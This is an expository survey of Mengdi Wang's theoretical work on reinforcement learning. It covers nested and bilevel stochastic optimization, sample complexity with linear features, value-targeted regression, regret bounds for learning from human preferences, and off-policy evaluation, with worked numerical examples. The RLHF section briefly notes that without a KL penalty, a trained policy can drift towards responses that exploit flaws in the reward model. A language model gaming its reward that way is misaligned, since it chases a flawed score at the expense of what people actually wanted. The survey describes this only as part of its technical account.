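# Mengdi Wang's reinforcement learning theory and its use in analysing learning from human feedback

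## Background, and a method for optimizing nested averages (2014–2018)

Mengdi Wang is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton (Princeton Engineering, *Mengdi Wang*). She took her doctorate at MIT in 2013 under Dimitri Bertsekas (IEEE Control Systems Society, *Mengdi Wang*). Much of her theoretical work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions. She and her co-authors study how much data and computation an agent needs to act well, a field the Institute for Advanced Study calls "provably efficient reinforcement learning" (*Mengdi Wang*).

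### States, actions and values

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent then collects a reward, and the world moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a machine is either good or worn, and the agent chooses each period whether to run or repair it. Running a good machine earns 5 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 1 and leaves it worn. Repair earns nothing and makes the machine good for the next period. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either with certainty or with given probabilities. One policy is to run the machine when it is good and repair it when it is worn.

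Later rewards usually count for less than present ones, so each period of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, here 1/2. The value function of a policy gives the expected total of these discounted rewards from each state. It satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. For the policy above,

V(good) = 5 + ½ · [½ V(good) + ½ V(worn)]

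V(worn) = 0 + ½ · V(good)

and the solution is V(good) = 8, V(worn) = 4. The Q-function gives the value of a state together with a first action, after which the agent follows the policy. Running the worn machine once and then returning to the policy is worth 1 + ½ · 4 = 3, less than the 4 from repairing it, so repair is the better choice. The best possible policy satisfies a Bellman equation of its own, with a maximum over actions on the right-hand side.

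The arithmetic was easy because the odds of wear were known. An agent that doesn't know them has to estimate them by running the machine and counting. The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times the data. Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with high probability. Optimization papers often bound the average error instead, but error rates convert to sample counts in much the same way. If the error after k samples is of order k^(-1/2), reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

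### From human choices to a policy

A language model also fits this scheme. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model is a policy, since it gives each possible response a probability. The model lacks a reward, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from human choices and trains the policy on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline in three stages.

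Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model to imitate human-written answers. Good written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

The second stage therefore collects comparisons. In one example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human judge preferred the second. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a function that scores a response to a prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the odds of preferring one option to another are the exponential of their reward difference:

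P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, and the absolute level of the rewards can't be determined from comparisons. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and response (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). The function that produces these numbers is called a feature map. Because the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the fit reduces to logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses.

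In the third stage developers train the policy to earn a high score from the reward model, minus a penalty:

average reward − τ · KL(new policy, starting policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting policy. The number τ sets the weight of the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, training can move the policy far from its starting point and towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Suppose the starting policy gives each of two responses a probability of one half, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. Without the penalty, the best policy would always choose the first response. With the penalty, the best policy chooses it 73% of the time when τ = 1 and 88% of the time when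 τ = ½.

### Averages inside averages

Wang's 2014 work with Ethan Fang and Han Liu belongs to general optimization theory and predates this pipeline, but the Bellman equation was one of its intended uses. It builds on stochastic gradient descent, a standard method in machine learning. To minimize an average over some random quantity, the algorithm draws one sample, computes its gradient, and takes a small step downhill. Each step is noisy, but the noise averages out because the sampled gradient is unbiased, meaning its mean is the true gradient.

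Wang, Fang and Liu (2014), in *Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent*, took on problems in which one average sits inside another. The task is to minimize

F(x) = f(g(x)), where f(y) = E[f_v(y)] and g(x) = E[g_w(x)]

and E denotes the average over the random quantities v and w. Only samples of g, of its derivative and of the derivative of f are available. By the chain rule the gradient of F is the derivative of g at x times the derivative of f at the point g(x). But nobody knows g(x). The obvious substitute is a single sample of it, and this fails.

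Suppose the inner sample is 1 or 3 with equal chance, so that g(x) = 2, and let f be the logarithm, whose derivative at y is 1/y. The correct outer derivative is 1/2, but estimating it from a single sample gives 1 or 1/3 with equal chance, which averages to 2/3. This error is a bias, so averaging more of these estimates does not remove it. Averaging the inner samples before taking the derivative reduces the bias. With two samples per step, the mean estimate falls to 7/12, and it approaches 1/2 as the batch grows.

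The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where one way to find a value function is to minimize the squared mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. In the machine example, at the correct values, the right-hand side is 5 + ½ · 8 = 9 for a run that leaves the machine good and 5 + ½ · 4 = 7 for a run that wears it. The average is 8, exactly V(good), so the true mismatch is zero. But the squared mismatch from any single run is 1, so an algorithm that minimized it would penalize the correct values because of the machine's randomness.

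Large batches are one cure. Zhang and Lan (2020), in *Optimal Algorithms for Convex Nested Stochastic Composite Optimization*, work out the cost: about 1/ε² inner samples at each step to make the bias as small as ε, and about 1/ε² steps, hence 1/ε⁴ samples in all. Stochastic compositional gradient descent (SCGD), the method of Wang and colleagues, avoids the batches by reusing old samples. It keeps a running estimate y of the inner value and alternates two updates:

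yₖ₊₁ = (1 − βₖ) · yₖ + βₖ · (new sample of g at xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αₖ · (sampled derivative of g at xₖ) · (sampled derivative of f at yₖ₊₁)

If x must stay within some allowed set, the second update also moves it back to the nearest allowed point. In the logarithm example, y would settle near 2 and the outer derivative near 1/2. The algorithm stores only the current x and y.

The running average y has trouble tracking g(x) because every step of x changes g(x), while the older samples in y were taken at earlier values of x. Wang and colleagues bound the squared tracking error after each step by three terms: the previous squared error multiplied by 1 − β, a drift term of order α²/β from the movement of x, and a noise term of order β² from the new sample. Where these balance, the squared error is of order α²/β² + β. The method needs two step sizes because this error vanishes only if β goes to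 zero, which reduces the noise, and α goes to zero faster, which makes x move slowly relative to y. For convex problems, their best choice is α = k^(-3/4) and β = k^(-1/2), which makes both parts of the squared error equal to k^(-1/2). The tracking error is then of order k^(-1/4) and enters the gradient as bias. The method as a whole approaches the minimum at the same rate.

A second version of the algorithm is faster when the inner function is smooth. It samples g at a point extrapolated beyond the newest x, in the direction of the last step. The weights make the current x exactly the weighted average of all these extrapolated points, so the part of the drift that is linear in x cancels and only the curvature of g leaves an error. The rates of 2014 stood as follows, beside those of ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a single average:

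| Objective | Nested, nonsmooth inner function | Nested, smooth | Single average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | k^(-1/4) | k^(-2/7) | k^(-1/2) |
| Strongly convex | k^(-2/3) | k^(-4/5) | k^(-1) |

A strongly convex function curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola, which makes its minimum easier to locate. The outer function has to be smooth throughout. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 on a convex problem takes 10,000 samples for a single average, 10 million for a smooth nested problem and 100 million for a nonsmooth one. The k^(-1/4) rate corresponds to 1/ε⁴ samples, which is no better in order than the batches in Zhang and Lan's calculation. But each step of the basic method takes little computation and needs no growing batch. Adding extrapolation reduces the number of samples needed.

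Wang and colleagues also tested the method in two small experiments. In a simulated regression with 30 inputs, two of which mattered, the extrapolated version converged faster than the basic one. On a shortest-path problem with two possible actions at each node, the method found the optimal decision rule.

### What was new, and what later work improved

The two-speed idea is older than 2014. Wang and colleagues credit Yuri Ermoliev, who proved that a scheme of this kind converges for composed averages; Wang, Liu and Fang (2016), in *Accelerating Stochastic Composition Optimization*, trace it to 1976. The 2014 paper added rates of convergence, a proof that covers constraints and nonsmooth inner functions, and the extrapolated version. In that paper, Wang and colleagues also conjectured that nested problems are intrinsically harder than single averages. The table could not settle this, because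 it compares proven results for particular algorithms and contains no lower bound for nested problems.

Most of the later evidence goes against the conjecture. In 2016 Wang, Ji Liu and Fang improved the convergence rate for smooth nonconvex problems from k^(-2/7) to k^(-4/9), measured by the squared length of the gradient because no such method can guarantee finding the global minimum. They also found that nesting does not slow convergence when the inner function is linear, as it is when estimating the value of a fixed policy. *A Single Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation Method for Nested Stochastic Optimization* (Ghadimi, Ruszczyński and Wang, 2018) then gave an algorithm for smooth nonconvex problems that needs about 1/ε² samples, the same order as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm keeps running averages of both the gradient and the inner value, and uses one sequence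 of step sizes for all its updates.

*Solving Stochastic Compositional Optimization is Nearly as Easy as Solving Stochastic Optimization* (Chen, Sun and Yin, 2020) reached that order with a smaller change. The old value of y refers to the previous x, so the method shifts it by the estimated change in g between the two points before averaging. With this correction, x no longer has to move more and more slowly than y. *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems* (Chen, Sun and Yin, 2021) showed that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the plain pair of updates also needs only about 1/ε² samples without the correction, using step sizes that shrink at the same rate. For smooth problems, much of the slow rate from 2014 therefore came from the choice of step sizes and the proof.

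In the convex case, Zhang and Lan also obtained 1/ε², even with a nonsmooth outer function, but they assumed that each layer is convex and that the outer one is nondecreasing wherever the inner one is not linear. Wang and colleagues had assumed only that the composition is convex, so that result does not refute the conjecture in its original setting. Zhang and Lan also proved that when the problem is strongly convex and the outer function is nonsmooth, no method for nested averages can beat the order 1/ε², whereas a single average takes 1/ε.

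### An optimum inside an objective

In bilevel optimization, the unknown inner quantity is the solution of a second optimization problem. Ghadimi and Wang (2018), in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming*, studied how to minimize f(x, Y(x)) over x, where Y(x) is the y that minimizes an inner objective g(x, y). In one of their examples, tuning a statistical model, the inner problem fits the model to training data for a given setting x, and the outer problem looks for the setting whose fitted model does best on separate validation data. Another example is a market in which leading firms choose their output first, knowing that the followers will respond with whatever suits them best. PARL, a later formulation of RLHF, has this form.

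A change in x acts on the outer objective directly and also through the inner solution, for which there is usually no formula. The second effect is nevertheless computable. At the inner minimum the derivative of g with respect to y is zero, and it has to remain zero as x moves. Differentiating that condition gives the rate at which the solution shifts. With one variable on each level,

dY/dx = − g_xy / g_yy

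where the subscripts mark second derivatives, and the full gradient of the outer objective is

dF/dx = f_x − (g_xy / g_yy) · f_y

This is the implicit gradient. With several variables, g_yy becomes a matrix, the Hessian, and the division becomes multiplication by its inverse. For example, let g = ½(y − x)² + ½y², so that Y(x) = x/2, and let f = ½(y − 3)². At x = 2, the inner solution is 1, f_y is −2, g_xy is −1 and g_yy is 2, so the implicit gradient is −1 and x should increase. An algorithm that held y fixed would compute a gradient of zero and leave x unchanged, because x does not appear in f.

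Ghadimi and Wang's algorithm has two loops. For the current x, the inner loop takes gradient steps on y and stops short of the exact solution. The outer loop uses this approximate y in the implicit gradient to update x. The scheme works because the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the approximate y and the true Y(x), so the inner loop can solve for y roughly at first and more accurately as x approaches a solution.

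When only noisy samples are available, inverting a sampled Hessian gives a biased estimate of the inverse, just as the average of 1/1 and 1/3 was not 1/2 in the logarithm example. Ghadimi and Wang instead use the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds for a between 0 and 1 and has a matrix counterpart. They pick one term at random and estimate its power by multiplying independent samples, which introduces no bias. Cutting the series off does introduce bias, but this shrinks exponentially with the number of terms allowed. For a nonconvex outer objective, the method takes about 1/ε² samples of the outer gradient and 1/ε³ of the inner one. Ghadimi and Wang write that, to their knowledge, these were the first finite-sample guarantees for stochastic bilevel problems.

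Nested averages are a special case of bilevel problems. As Chen and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper, an average solves a small optimization problem, since E[h(x)] is the y that minimizes the expected squared distance between y and a random sample of h(x). If this is the inner objective and f depends only on y, the bilevel problem becomes a nested average. A gradient step on y is then the running average of SCGD, and the implicit gradient reduces to the chain rule. The same paper's analysis lowers the total number of inner steps needed for the general bilevel problem from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε², with a fixed number of inner steps for each update of x.

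But solving the general problem takes more than averaging. When the inner objective is a squared distance, its Hessian is a known constant, whereas in other bilevel problems the algorithm has to estimate the Hessian and its inverse. Ghadimi and Wang also require the inner objective to be strongly convex in y for every x. Without strong convexity, the inner problem can have several solutions, unlike an average, which always exists and is unique. The best y may then jump from one solution to another as x changes, and the implicit gradient does not exist at the jump.

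## Learning to act from few samples: linear features and value-targeted regression (2019–2020)

The sample counts so far were for general optimization problems. In a Markov decision process, the count also depends on the number of states and actions. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that estimates every state-action pair separately needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples to find a policy within ε of the best from every starting state. If the state is a camera image, S is so large that collecting this many samples is impractical. In *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (2019), Lin Yang and Mengdi Wang, then both at Princeton, showed how a feature map can replace this table of separate estimates.

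Their agent can query a simulator with any state and action and receive a random next state, so it does not yet have to explore to reach informative states.

### Linear features in place of a table

Yang and Wang assume that the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)·ψ₁(s′) + … + φ_K(s,a)·ψ_K(s′)

The agent knows the feature map φ, which gives K numbers for each state and action. It does not know the functions ψ, which have a value for every possible next state. That leaves S × K unknown numbers, far too many to learn when S is large. But the agent can plan without them. To compare actions it needs only the average value of the next state, and under this model

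average of V(s′) = φ₁(s,a)·w₁ + … + φ_K(s,a)·w_K, where w_k = sum over s′ of ψ_k(s′)·V(s′)

So K weights are enough, however many states there are.

The machine from the previous section fits this model with K = 2. Repair has the features (1, 0), running a worn machine has (0, 1), and running a good machine has (½, ½). With the values 8 for good and 4 for worn, the weights are also 8 and 4. The average next value from running a good machine is ½ · 8 + ½ · 4 = 6, which gives 5 + ½ · 6 = 8 as before. The agent can find both weights by sampling repairs and runs of a worn machine. It never has to run a good one, because the features already place that choice halfway between the other two.

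Under the linear transition model, the Q-function of every policy is the reward plus a weighted sum of features. The converse can fail, because the Q-functions of all policies may be linear in the features even when the transitions are not. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to a function in the linear class gives a new function, which may lie outside the class. The Bellman error is the largest distance between such a result and the class. Yang and Wang proved that, if the class contains the reward, the Bellman error is zero exactly when the transitions are linear. An algorithm that repeatedly applies the Bellman equation then stays inside the class. When the Bellman error is not zero, the algorithm has to approximate each result by a function in the class, and the errors can build up.

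### From a basic algorithm to an optimal one

The basic algorithm starts with all weights at zero and picks K representative state-action pairs whose features are not too alike. For each pair, it draws a batch of next states and averages the current value estimates over them. It then solves K linear equations to turn these averages into new weights. It repeats the sampling and solving a number of times proportional to 1/(1 − γ), up to a logarithm. In total, it needs about K/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) samples, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how strongly the features magnify errors at the representative pairs.

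The power of seven is higher than necessary, and Yang and Wang reduced it to three by adding an assumption and changing the algorithm in two ways. They assumed that there are state-action pairs, called anchors, such that every other pair's features are a weighted average of the anchors' features, with no negative weights. In the machine example, the anchors are repairing the machine and running it when it is worn. Because no weight is negative, an estimate that is too low at every anchor is too low everywhere.

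The refined algorithm exploits this by lowering its estimate at each anchor by a margin for sampling error. For each state, it also keeps the highest value estimate found so far. The estimates then never exceed what applying the Bellman equation once more under the current policy would give and, by repeating the argument, never exceed that policy's true value. From one round to the next, the estimates can only rise towards the optimum, a property Yang and Wang call monotonicity.

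The other change is variance reduction. At the start of each outer round, the algorithm uses a large batch to estimate the average next value under a fixed reference value function. The inner rounds then estimate only how the current value function differs from the reference. This difference is small, so small batches suffice. The proof tightens the bound further by tracking the actual variance of next-state values along a run, instead of assuming the worst possible noise at every step.

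The refined method needs about K/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. Yang and Wang also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithms, because a table with K state-action pairs is itself a special case of the linear model. The following numbers ignore constants and logarithms and take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1:

| Method | Order of samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Table with 10⁹ state-action pairs | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10¹⁴ |
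| Basic method, K = 100 | K/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) | 10¹¹ |
| Refined method, K = 100 | K/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10⁷ |

The anchor assumption may require more anchors than features, and Yang and Wang note that the sample count then grows with the number of anchors. If all the feature vectors lie on a circle, for instance, none is a weighted average of the others. Every distinct vector then needs its own anchor, and the method can need as many samples as a tabular one.

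### When the features are slightly wrong

Real features rarely fit the transitions exactly. Yang and Wang allow the true next-state distribution to differ from the nearest linear model by up to ξ in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. The basic method's policy then loses up to about ξ/(1 − γ)³ in value, with the same factors left out. At γ = 0.9 this multiplies the error by 1,000, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires ξ below about 0.0001.

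Du, Kakade, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). They considered tasks of H steps and features of dimension d that predict the Q-function of every policy to within a small error δ. If δ is of order √(H/d) or larger, there are tasks in which any algorithm needs a number of trial runs exponential in H, even if it knows all the transitions.

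Their hard case is a binary tree of depth H with a reward of 1 at a single leaf. They give each state a random feature vector, and in high dimensions such vectors are nearly at right angles. Using the rewarded leaf's vector as the weights therefore predicts a value of 1 at that leaf and almost 0 at the others. A good linear predictor exists, but every leaf's vector would make an equally plausible one, so the features don't usefully narrow down where the reward is. The agent has to try the leaves, and with H = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ of them.

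The same lower bound holds when the features approximate the transitions. This is compatible with Yang and Wang's result because the two papers measure error differently. Du and colleagues let each transition probability be off by δ, whereas Yang and Wang bound the total error over all next states. A model that is off by 0.001 for each of a million next states meets the first condition with δ = 0.001, but its errors add up to 1,000. Du and colleagues note that polynomial sample bounds still hold when the total variation error is small.

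### Value-targeted regression

Without a simulator, an agent learns only about the states it reaches, and its mistakes reduce the reward it earns while learning. The usual measure of this loss is regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned, added up over all episodes. If regret grows like √T over T steps, the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T. Ayoub, Jia, Szepesvári, Wang and Yang studied this setting in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020).

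Their agent knows a family of transition models that contains the true one. The main example is the linear mixture model

P(s′|s,a) = θ₁·P₁(s′|s,a) + … + θ_d·P_d(s′|s,a)

where the agent knows the component models P₁ to P_d and has to learn the d weights. In a queueing network, for example, the unknown weights could be arrival and service rates. Here there are only d unknown numbers, whereas in the 2019 model the functions ψ were unknown at every state.

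Ayoub and colleagues fit a model by making it predict the next state's value, rather than the next state itself, as is usual. After each transition, the agent looks up V(s′), using the value function it planned with in that episode. At the end of the episode, it chooses the model whose predicted averages of V(s′) have the smallest total squared error over all past transitions. This method does not train the model to distinguish between next states of equal value, because the agent has no need to tell them apart.

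In the previous section, the machine's randomness made correct values look wrong when they were judged by squared error. Here the value function stays fixed while the model varies, so the randomness adds the same expected amount to every model's squared error and does not bias the choice between models.

The best-fitting model may still be wrong, so the agent keeps a confidence set of all models whose predictions on past data are close to those of the best fit. Before each episode, it optimistically picks the model in this set that predicts the highest total reward and follows the best policy for that model. If the true model is in the set, the predicted reward is at least as high as the best achievable one. The episode's regret is then at most the gap between the predicted reward and the policy's actual average reward. Apart from noise that averages out, this gap is the sum of the chosen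 model's errors in predicting next-state values. The regression works on these same errors, so when they are large enough to cause high regret, they also give the agent data that shrink the set.

Bounding the regret requires knowing how often the promise can be badly wrong. The eluder dimension, introduced by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, measures this. Given a class of functions and a sequence of inputs, a new input is independent at scale ε if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier inputs (the root of their summed squared differences is at most ε) but differ by more than ε on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, all at the same scale, which may be ε or larger. For linear functions with d weights, it is about d, up to logarithmic factors. For a class in which each function is zero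 everywhere except at one point of its own, it is as large as the number of points, because two functions can agree on all earlier points and still differ at the next. The tree of Du and colleagues is hard for a similar reason.

For linear mixtures with episodes of H steps, the paper's headline regret bound is of order d√(H³T), regardless of the number of states and actions. The formal statement uses n episodes rather than T = nH steps and gives d√(H³n), which is smaller by a factor of √H. With d = 10 and H = 10, the formal bound gives an average regret of about 1 per episode after 100,000 episodes, out of a possible reward of 10. Ayoub and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(HdT), so the headline bound is a factor of H√d above the lower bound.

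Later work narrowed the gap in a related setting. Li and Luo (2024) report in *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* that Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved a lower bound of dH√T for linear mixtures whose transitions may change between steps of an episode, and that an optimistic algorithm nearly attains it. This bound grows linearly in d, as does the 2020 bound of Ayoub and colleagues. But Ayoub and colleagues assumed the same transitions at every step, which leaves less to learn, so the later result does not close the gap in their setting. Li and Luo also analysed an agent that draws a plausible model at random instead of taking the most optimistic one. Averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, its regret is of order d√(H³T log T), which matches the 2020 bound apart from the logarithm.

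For general model families, finding the most optimistic model in the set is computationally intractable, and efficient methods exist only for special cases.

### Removing the parts one at a time

Ayoub and colleagues ran two small experiments to separate the effect of how the model is fitted from the effect of how the agent explores. They combined each of two ways of fitting the model, by next states or by values, with each of two ways of exploring, optimism or the ε-greedy rule. The ε-greedy rule follows the current best policy but takes a random action with a small probability, which they tuned for each task.

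RiverSwim is a chain of three to five states with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. Swimming left always succeeds, but swimming right, against the current, often leaves the agent in place. Over 100,000 episodes, the agent with both optimism and value targets clearly had the lowest regret, and the others barely had time to learn a good policy. Without optimism, agents did worse with value targets than with ordinary next-state counts.

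In the second task, WideTree, the first of two choices decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. The second choice leads to one of many end states and does not affect the reward. The optimistic agent with value targets learned a poor model of the end states but still found the right first choice quickly. The optimistic agent that modelled next states kept exploring the irrelevant second choice and learned even more slowly than the ε-greedy agents. A variant that used both kinds of target performed much like value targets alone. Ayoub and colleagues designed the task to show the advantage of value targets, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but are little evidence of how often such cases occur.

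DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, used value targets on a larger scale, and its developers arrived at them independently. It learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games with a model trained to predict values, and it matched or beat the strongest alternatives without optimistic exploration. Ayoub and colleagues read this result as support for value targets. They attribute MuZero's success without optimism to the choice of tasks, since careless exploration hurts performance in some environments but not in others. MuZero's success doesn't test the regret theory, which is about the optimistic agent.

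### Exploration when the feedback is a preference

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) builds on value-targeted regression for an agent that learns from human choices. In each episode the agent runs two policies, and a person says which of the two trajectories is better. The agent fits both the transitions and the preferences, keeps every policy that could still be the best, and runs the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. Because it never sees a reward, it cannot directly compute the values that serve as regression targets, so it measures its uncertainty about transitions by the largest disagreement over all bounded value functions. Regret grows like √n over n episodes, with a factor that depends on the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference models.

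Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, also fit transitions this way, citing Ayoub and colleagues. Their regression target is a function that the agent fixes before it sees the next state, such as the one for which the plausible models' predictions differ most. The feedback comes from M sources, each of which may deviate from the ideal preference probabilities by a total of ω over n episodes. When the transitions are known, regret is of order √(n/M) + ω. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 10, this is about 60, ignoring constants. They show that an agent that pools all labels as if they were unbiased can incur regret of order ω√n, which is 1,000 in this example. If the agent must also learn the transitions, extra sources don't help it do so, because they all judge the same trajectories.

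These two papers use the regression method, not just the eluder dimension. Liwei Wang and Zhaoran Wang are co-authors of the 2022 paper, but Mengdi Wang is not an author of either. The papers are evidence that other groups adopted the method, but they don't show whether her own papers on RLHF use it.

Much RLHF theory does not need value-targeted regression because it considers a language model giving one answer to one prompt, with no next state to predict. Only the exploration problem remains, and several methods solve it with regret of order √T. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for VPO when rewards are linear in the features. VPO adds a regularizing term to the reward fit. For problems with many steps, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses randomized exploration instead of optimism and selects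 informative comparisons so that the human judge has fewer questions to answer.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, found that single-turn RLHF needs no deliberate exploration. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy, and gets a preference between them. It then refits the reward model and switches to the policy that maximises the fitted reward minus the KL penalty, with no bonus for uncertainty. Over T rounds, regret grows only like log T, multiplied by the eluder dimension and a factor that depends on the penalty. Earlier work had reached log T for the Bradley-Terry model, but used optimism to explore.

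The penalty changes the answer because it limits how far any sensible policy can move from the starting policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight τ, the best policy gives each response between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its starting probability. Without a penalty, the best policy might always produce a response that the starting policy produces once in a million times, and an agent that never tried it would miss out on a lot of reward. With τ = 1, no candidate policy produces that response more than about 2.7 times in a million, so a mistake about its reward has almost no effect, and any response that does matter already appears in the data.

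The penalty also reduces the loss caused by errors in the estimated rewards. Without it, a small error can switch the policy entirely from one response to another, and the loss is proportional to the error. The penalty makes the policy shift smoothly, and the loss is then proportional to the square of the error. If the estimation error after t rounds is about 1/√t, the losses over 10,000 rounds add up to about 200 without the penalty and about 10 with it.

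This is consistent with the RiverSwim result, because there the agent had to act over many steps and no penalty tied it to a starting policy. In RLHF, regret is measured against the policy that scores best after the penalty, so it mostly leaves out excellent responses that the starting policy almost never gives. The guarantee also weakens as the penalty does, because the bound contains the factor e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. In simulations with six possible responses and τ = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as the optimistic methods, with slightly higher total regret.

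Their theorem also requires the true reward or preference function to be in the class the algorithm fits. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement and bounds the extra regret when the class doesn't contain the true function, but its algorithms go back to using optimistic bonuses. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) covers a broader family of preference models but relies on sufficiently diverse features. It is an open question whether greedy sampling keeps its near-logarithmic regret without such features.

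## Estimating a policy's value from old data, with rewards and then with preferences (2020–2026)

The agents described so far gathered their own data, from a simulator or by acting. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the value of one policy, the target policy, from data gathered by another, the behaviour policy. For example, a hospital that cannot simply try a new treatment rule on patients could use records from the old rule to estimate how well the new one would work.

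One approach, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by how much likelier it is under the target policy than under the behaviour policy, which collected the data. Suppose the behaviour policy picks action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the target policy always picks B. In episodes of five steps, only one in 100,000 will have B at every step. Importance sampling multiplies that episode's reward by 100,000 and discards all the others, so the estimate is extremely noisy. Each further step makes the usable episodes ten times rarer.

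In *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), Yaqi Duan and Wang analysed a method that avoids these products of weights and works when the behaviour policy is unknown. A later version added Zeyu Jia as an author.

### Regression backwards from the last step

The method is now usually called fitted Q-evaluation. It starts at the end of the episode, where no future reward remains, and works backwards. At each step, it reuses all the recorded transitions and gives each one a target equal to the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state under the policy being evaluated. It then estimates the Q-function for that step by fitting a function of the state and action to these targets by least squares. It uses this estimate to compute the next-state values for the preceding step.

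The machine from the first section can serve as an example, with no discounting and a policy that runs it when good and repairs it when worn. In the last period, a good machine is worth 5 and a worn one 0. If the records contain ten runs of a good machine, six of which left it good, the regression target for the second-to-last period is 5 + 5 = 10 in six cases and 5 + 0 = 5 in four. With a separate feature for each state and action, least squares returns the average, 8, while the true value is 7.5.

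A model-based method estimates from the same records that a good machine stays good with probability 0.6, and computes 5 + 0.6 · 5 = 8, the same answer as fitted Q-evaluation. Duan and Wang proved that, for any linear features, fitted Q-evaluation gives exactly the same answer as estimating a model and plugging it into the Bellman equation. With d features, the model is a d × d matrix that predicts the average features of the next state and action. The transition "probabilities" it implies can be negative, but this does no harm because the value estimate uses only the predicted averages.

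### The error and its lower bound

For episodes of H steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and N recorded transitions, the error is, to leading order and ignoring constants,

|estimate − true value| ≈ H² · √((1 + χ²)/N)

Here χ² is the restricted chi-squared divergence between the target policy's visits and the data. For a function class Q,

1 + χ² = the largest value, over functions f in Q, of (average of f under the target policy)² / (average of f² in the data)

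The average under the target policy gives more weight to early steps, because more reward remains after them. The factor H² arises because there are about H regressions, and the noise in each can be as large as the remaining reward, which is at most H.

If each of the two actions above has its own feature, the function that makes the ratio largest is 0 for A and 1 for B. Its average under the target policy is 1 and its average square in the data is 0.1, so 1 + χ² is 10. Because only a tenth of the data concern B, the estimate needs ten times as many records as it would with data from the target policy. If both actions instead share one constant feature, every function in the class has the same value for A and B, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate needs no extra records.

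This gain is real only if the shared feature is correct. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the shared fit predicts 0.9 for both, and more data will not correct the error. The divergence would still be 1, because it measures how well the data cover the function class, not whether the class contains the true function.

Features can also make coverage worse than it appears from visit counts. In an example by Duan and Wang, two states appear equally often in the data, but each record mixes two features in proportions z and 1 − z, while the target policy involves only the first feature. Then 1 + χ² equals 1 + 1/(2z − 1)², which is 5 at z = 0.75, 101 at z = 0.55, and grows without bound as z approaches ½, where the data no longer distinguish the states.

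Duan and Wang also proved a nearly matching lower bound, and in this sense the method is minimax-optimal. To prove it, they take a decision process and shift its transitions slightly towards high-value states. If the shift is of order 1/√N, N records are not enough to tell reliably which of the two processes produced them, but the target policy has a different value in each. Any estimator must therefore be wrong about at least one of the processes, by an amount proportional to the same mismatch, with probability at least 1/6.

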